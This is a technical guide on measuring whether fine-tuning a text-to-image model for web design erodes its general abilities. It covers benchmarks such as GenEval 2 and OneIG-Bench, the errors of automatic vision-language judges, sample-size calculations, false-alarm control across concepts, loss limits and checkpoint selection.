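GenEval scores images generated from 553 short prompts, using one network to detect the objects and CLIP to identify their colours. Kamath and colleagues had people check the results for eight image models. Qwen-Image scored 81.4 percent on GenEval, but people judged 92.4 percent of its pictures correct. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the gap was 17.7 points. With rewritten prompts, people judged 96.7 percent of that model's pictures correct, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models have almost no room left to improve.

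Saturation is a bigger problem for ranking models than for finding damage, because a model that starts near the top can still lose points. GenEval clearly showed the collapse of Z-Image-Turbo after ordinary fine-tuning on anime. But GenEval's prompts are easy, so a model could lose harder abilities without scoring lower.

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 to be harder, with 800 prompts that each contain 3 to 10 parts, where a part is an object, a property, a number or a relation. A vision-language model answers one question per part, and the scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the probabilities for "three red apples" are 0.95 for apples, 0.95 for red and 0.10 for three. Their ordinary average is 0.67. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.45, which better reflects that the picture as a whole is wrong.

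Human raters found that Qwen-Image with rewriting got 85.3 percent of the parts right but only 35.8 percent of whole prompts. Even the best models almost never succeeded on the longest prompts. Those prompts can't reveal much damage from post-training, because the base model would already fail nearly all of them. A firm should therefore separate the results by prompt length and rely mainly on lengths where its base model often succeeds.

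DPG-Bench, which *ELLA* (2024) introduced, has 1,065 prompts with longer descriptions. Its score is the average share of questions about each prompt that the picture passes. Recent models have similar scores. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) lists 88.3 for Qwen-Image, 88.1 for Z-Image and 84.9 for Z-Image-Turbo. But *PromptEcho* reports 86.9 for Z-Image before training, and this 1.2-point difference is larger than the whole gain from that training. A firm should always run the base model itself instead of copying the score from a developer's report.

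*OneIG-Bench* (2025) has 1,120 English prompts for general objects, portraits, stylised pictures, text and knowledge. Its overall score is the mean of five scores, which *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists as alignment with the prompt, text, reasoning, style and diversity. If text improved by 10 points and alignment fell by 10, the mean would stay the same. This weakens the encouraging result from SenseNova, whose OneIG score hardly changed after infographic training. Bad pictures can also score well on diversity. Janus-Pro, an older model, scores 0.365 on diversity and 0.553 on alignment, while Qwen-Image scores 0.197 and 0.882. The firm should use the five separate scores and ignore the mean.

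### Benchmarks for text and layout

The text score in OneIG-Bench also combines measurements that are better kept apart:

S = 1 − min(φ, ED)(1 − CR)(1 − WAC)/φ

ED is the average edit distance per picture, CR is the share of pictures with no errors, WAC is the share of words spelled correctly, and φ is 100 for English. A model that averages 10 wrong characters per picture, spells 90 percent of words correctly and makes mistakes in half its pictures would still score 0.995. A web design firm should report CR directly, since a single misspelt menu item can make a page unusable.

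LongText-Bench, from *X-Omni* (2025), has 160 prompts in eight settings, including 20 for web pages. Most of its English texts are 10 to 50 words long. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes the benchmark as largely saturated, with top models scoring roughly 0.96 to 0.99. The fast version of Boogu-Image scored well despite visible flaws in dense layouts, because the benchmark checks only the words. The web page prompts are still a useful start for the first group, but the firm needs longer ones of its own.

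For those prompts, it can use the categories of *UltraText Bench* (2026), which covers pictures with text in many places. The benchmark rates accuracy, completeness, readability, position, layout and how well the text fits the scene.

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measures position more exactly. It argues that FID and CLIP score miss what designers need, and uses measures such as intersection over union, which is the area shared by the intended and actual boxes divided by the total area they cover. If a line of text 16 pixels high is 3 pixels too low, the boxes share 13 of the 19 rows they cover, and the score is 0.68. The same shift in a photograph 300 pixels high gives 0.98. The firm should therefore set separate limits for text and pictures, and can use this measure only when the prompt specifies positions.

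*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers both design and general pictures. It has 1,000 prompts and divides image quality into 56 criteria, including text accuracy, text layout, graphic design, animals and anatomy. A vision-language model grades each picture as fail, pass or excellent on each relevant criterion. This model was trained on more than 130,000 pictures rated by people with art degrees. The 18 tested models differed most on text accuracy.

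The judge ranked those models almost as experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. But the models' overall scores ranged from 48 to 65 points, while a base model and its trained version may be only a point or two apart. A high correlation across such a wide range doesn't show that the judge can detect so small a difference.

### How automatic judges err

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, tested whether vision-language models notice small design faults. They worked with designers to damage good web pages in controlled ways, such as by changing the spacing or typography. When rating each page separately, Qwen3.8-Max gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original in 86.4 percent of cases. When asked to choose the damaged page from the pair, it was right about 80 percent of the time, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, about 91 percent.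 Model judges should therefore compare the base and trained models' pages side by side, in random order.

A model can win most of its comparisons without making good pages. In a separate part of *AUV-Bench*, where language models wrote web pages as code, Kimi-K3 won 79.5 percent of its comparisons with other models, but its pages averaged only 3.18 out of 5 on a scale calibrated to designers' ratings. A firm should therefore also have designers rate a sample of pages without knowing which model made them. The benchmark's eight criteria, which include colour, typography, layout and the fit between pictures and text, apply equally well to pages drawn by an image model.

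Automated judges miss some kinds of fault more often than others. In *IGenBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from people's on 2.5 percent of questions about titles, but on 12.1 percent of those about how charts represent data, mostly because it missed errors. Judges can also be too strict. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as incorrect, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct.

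If a judge makes the same errors with both models, a real change usually looks smaller. For example, if the judge passes 95 percent of good pictures and 10 percent of bad ones, a fall in the true success rate from 80 to 70 percent appears as a fall from 78 to 69.5. The more serious danger for a design model is that training changes the judge's errors. If the trained model's pictures are paler and the judge passes only 88 percent of its good ones, a true success rate of 80 percent appears as 72.4, so the measured rate falls by 5.6 points even if the true rate hasn't changed.

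To check for this, people should label a random sample of perhaps 200 pictures from each model, without knowing which model made them. Using a second judge from a different developer is a cheaper but weaker check, because both judges can make the same mistakes. Kamath and colleagues also found that judges became less accurate on image models released after them, though this affected Soft-TIFA less. They recommend open-weights judges, since a company can change a closed one between tests.

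Judging the text in an image is somewhat easier. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) replaced one text-reading program with another and got consistent error rates. A general vision-language model may be less suitable if it reads "Bok a table" as "Book a table".

### How many pictures are enough

Suppose the base model succeeds on 80 of 100 pictures and the trained model on 70 of another 100. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the difference, is

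√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n is the number of pictures per model. Here it is 6.1 points, so the fall of 10 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. With 400 pictures per model the standard error is 3.0 points, the same fall is about 3.3 standard errors, and chance would produce it about one time in a thousand.

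Detecting a smaller loss takes many more pictures. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, a firm needs about 290 pictures per model if the success rate falls from 80 to 70 percent, and about 1,090 if it falls from 80 to 75 percent.

Using the same seeds for both models can reduce these numbers. Let b be the share of pairs that go from good to bad, and c the share that go from bad to good. The fall is b − c, and its standard error is

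√[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n]

If the outcomes for a shared seed were unrelated, b would be 24 percent, c would be 14 percent, and the standard error for 100 pairs would again be 6.1 points. But a lightly trained model often draws nearly the same picture as its base. If b is 13 percent and c is 3 percent, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the same fall of 10 points is 2.6 standard errors. After heavy training, most of this reduction in standard error disappears.

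Several seeds for one prompt are less informative than the same number of different prompts, because a model that gets a prompt wrong with one seed tends to get it wrong with the others. If the changes for four seeds of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, then 400 pairs from 100 prompts give about as much information as 400/(1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 210, independent pairs. The simplest solution is to average the change within each prompt and calculate the standard error from those 100 averages.

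*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimated this kind of noise for a FLUX.2-klein model. The standard error of its main score was about 2.4 points with one picture per prompt and 1.2 with four. If two such checkpoints are compared using four pictures per prompt, and their errors are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.7 points. A gap of less than about 3.3 points could therefore plausibly be chance.

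### False alarms among hundreds of concepts

An average over all prompts can hide the loss of a few concepts, so the firm also needs results for each concept. But if it tests 500 concepts at the 5 percent significance level, it should expect about 25 false alarms even if training has changed nothing.

A two-stage test can remove most false alarms without drawing hundreds of pictures of every concept. First, each model draws every concept with 20 seeds, which makes 10,000 pictures per model. With 20 seeds, a fall in a concept's success rate from 80 to 30 percent is about 3.7 standard errors, so the test will catch most such losses. The firm then retests each flagged concept with 200 new seeds and a stricter significance level, such as 1 percent. This will clear about 24 or 25 of 25 false alarms.

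The second test needs new seeds because a concept may have been flagged partly through bad luck with the first pictures, and reusing their seeds would carry that bad luck over. The first stage also misses most small losses, since a fall from 80 to 70 percent is less than one standard error with 20 pictures. Concepts that customers depend on should therefore go straight to the larger test. A firm that makes websites for restaurants, for example, might list its hundred most requested dishes.

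Without a second stage, the firm can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method. The firm sorts the 500 p-values (the probabilities of seeing such a fall by chance) from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/500, and flags the first k concepts. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flagged concepts should be false alarms if the tests are independent or related in certain simple ways.

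### Setting the acceptable loss

Before training, the firm should decide how large a drop in general ability it will accept, because seeing attractive web pages from the trained model might tempt it to relax the limit. The limit should depend on how serious a failure would be. If the model generates 1,000 photographs a month for customers' pages, a drop of 3 percentage points in its success rate means about 30 more bad photographs that someone has to replace.

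The firm should require that the whole 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the measured change plus or minus two standard errors, excludes any loss larger than the limit. Failing to find a significant loss is not enough, because a very small test will rarely find one. Suppose the limit is a loss of 3 points, the measured loss is 1 point, and 10 percent of the pairs change, for better or worse. With 400 pairs, the interval runs from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.1, so the model hasn't passed. With 1,600 pairs, it runs from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 0.5, so the model passes.

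A second limit should apply to individual concepts. For example, the firm could reject any model whose score on an essential concept has fallen by 20 points or more on the larger test.

A model post-trained on web design should meet an absolute standard as well as improve on the base model. Deganutti and colleagues, who consulted design experts, call a task mostly solved above 95 percent and unsolved below 80 percent. Even 95 percent is too low for the separate parts of a page. If a page has 20 parts and each is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 36 percent of pages are completely right. At 98 percent per part, 67 percent are. The firm should set its standard for whole pages, based on how many faulty ones it can correct or regenerate.

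### Choosing a checkpoint

Training usually produces several checkpoints, and the last may not be the best. The table shows invented results for three checkpoints. The firm has set limits of 3 points for unrelated prompts, tested with 1,600 pairs, and 5 points for prompts with shared words, tested with 800 pairs. The figures in brackets are the lower ends of the confidence intervals.

| Training steps | Acceptable web pages | Change on unrelated prompts | Change on prompts with shared words |
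|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 52% | −0.5 (−1.8) | −1.0 (−3.2) |
| 2,000 | 61% | −1.0 (−2.6) | −2.0 (−4.6) |
| 4,000 | 66% | −2.5 (−4.4) | −6.0 (−9.1) |

The firm should choose the checkpoint with the best web pages among those that meet every limit, here the one at 2,000 steps. The last checkpoint produces better pages, and its measured loss on unrelated prompts is 2.5 points, but the true loss could well exceed 3. A single weighted score would be simpler, but a large enough gain in web pages could offset any loss, even one the firm had ruled out. For a LoRA, each strength setting counts as a separate candidate, so the last checkpoint might pass at 70 percent strength.

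Comparing many candidates creates another statistical problem, because the one with the highest score probably owes some of it to luck. The firm should therefore choose with one set of prompts and confirm the result with another. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), for example, used 50,000 prompts for training, a separate 800 for development and the official 800 of GenEval 2 only for evaluation. If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the firm needs new prompts before it tests another, since reusing the final set would make it part of the selection.
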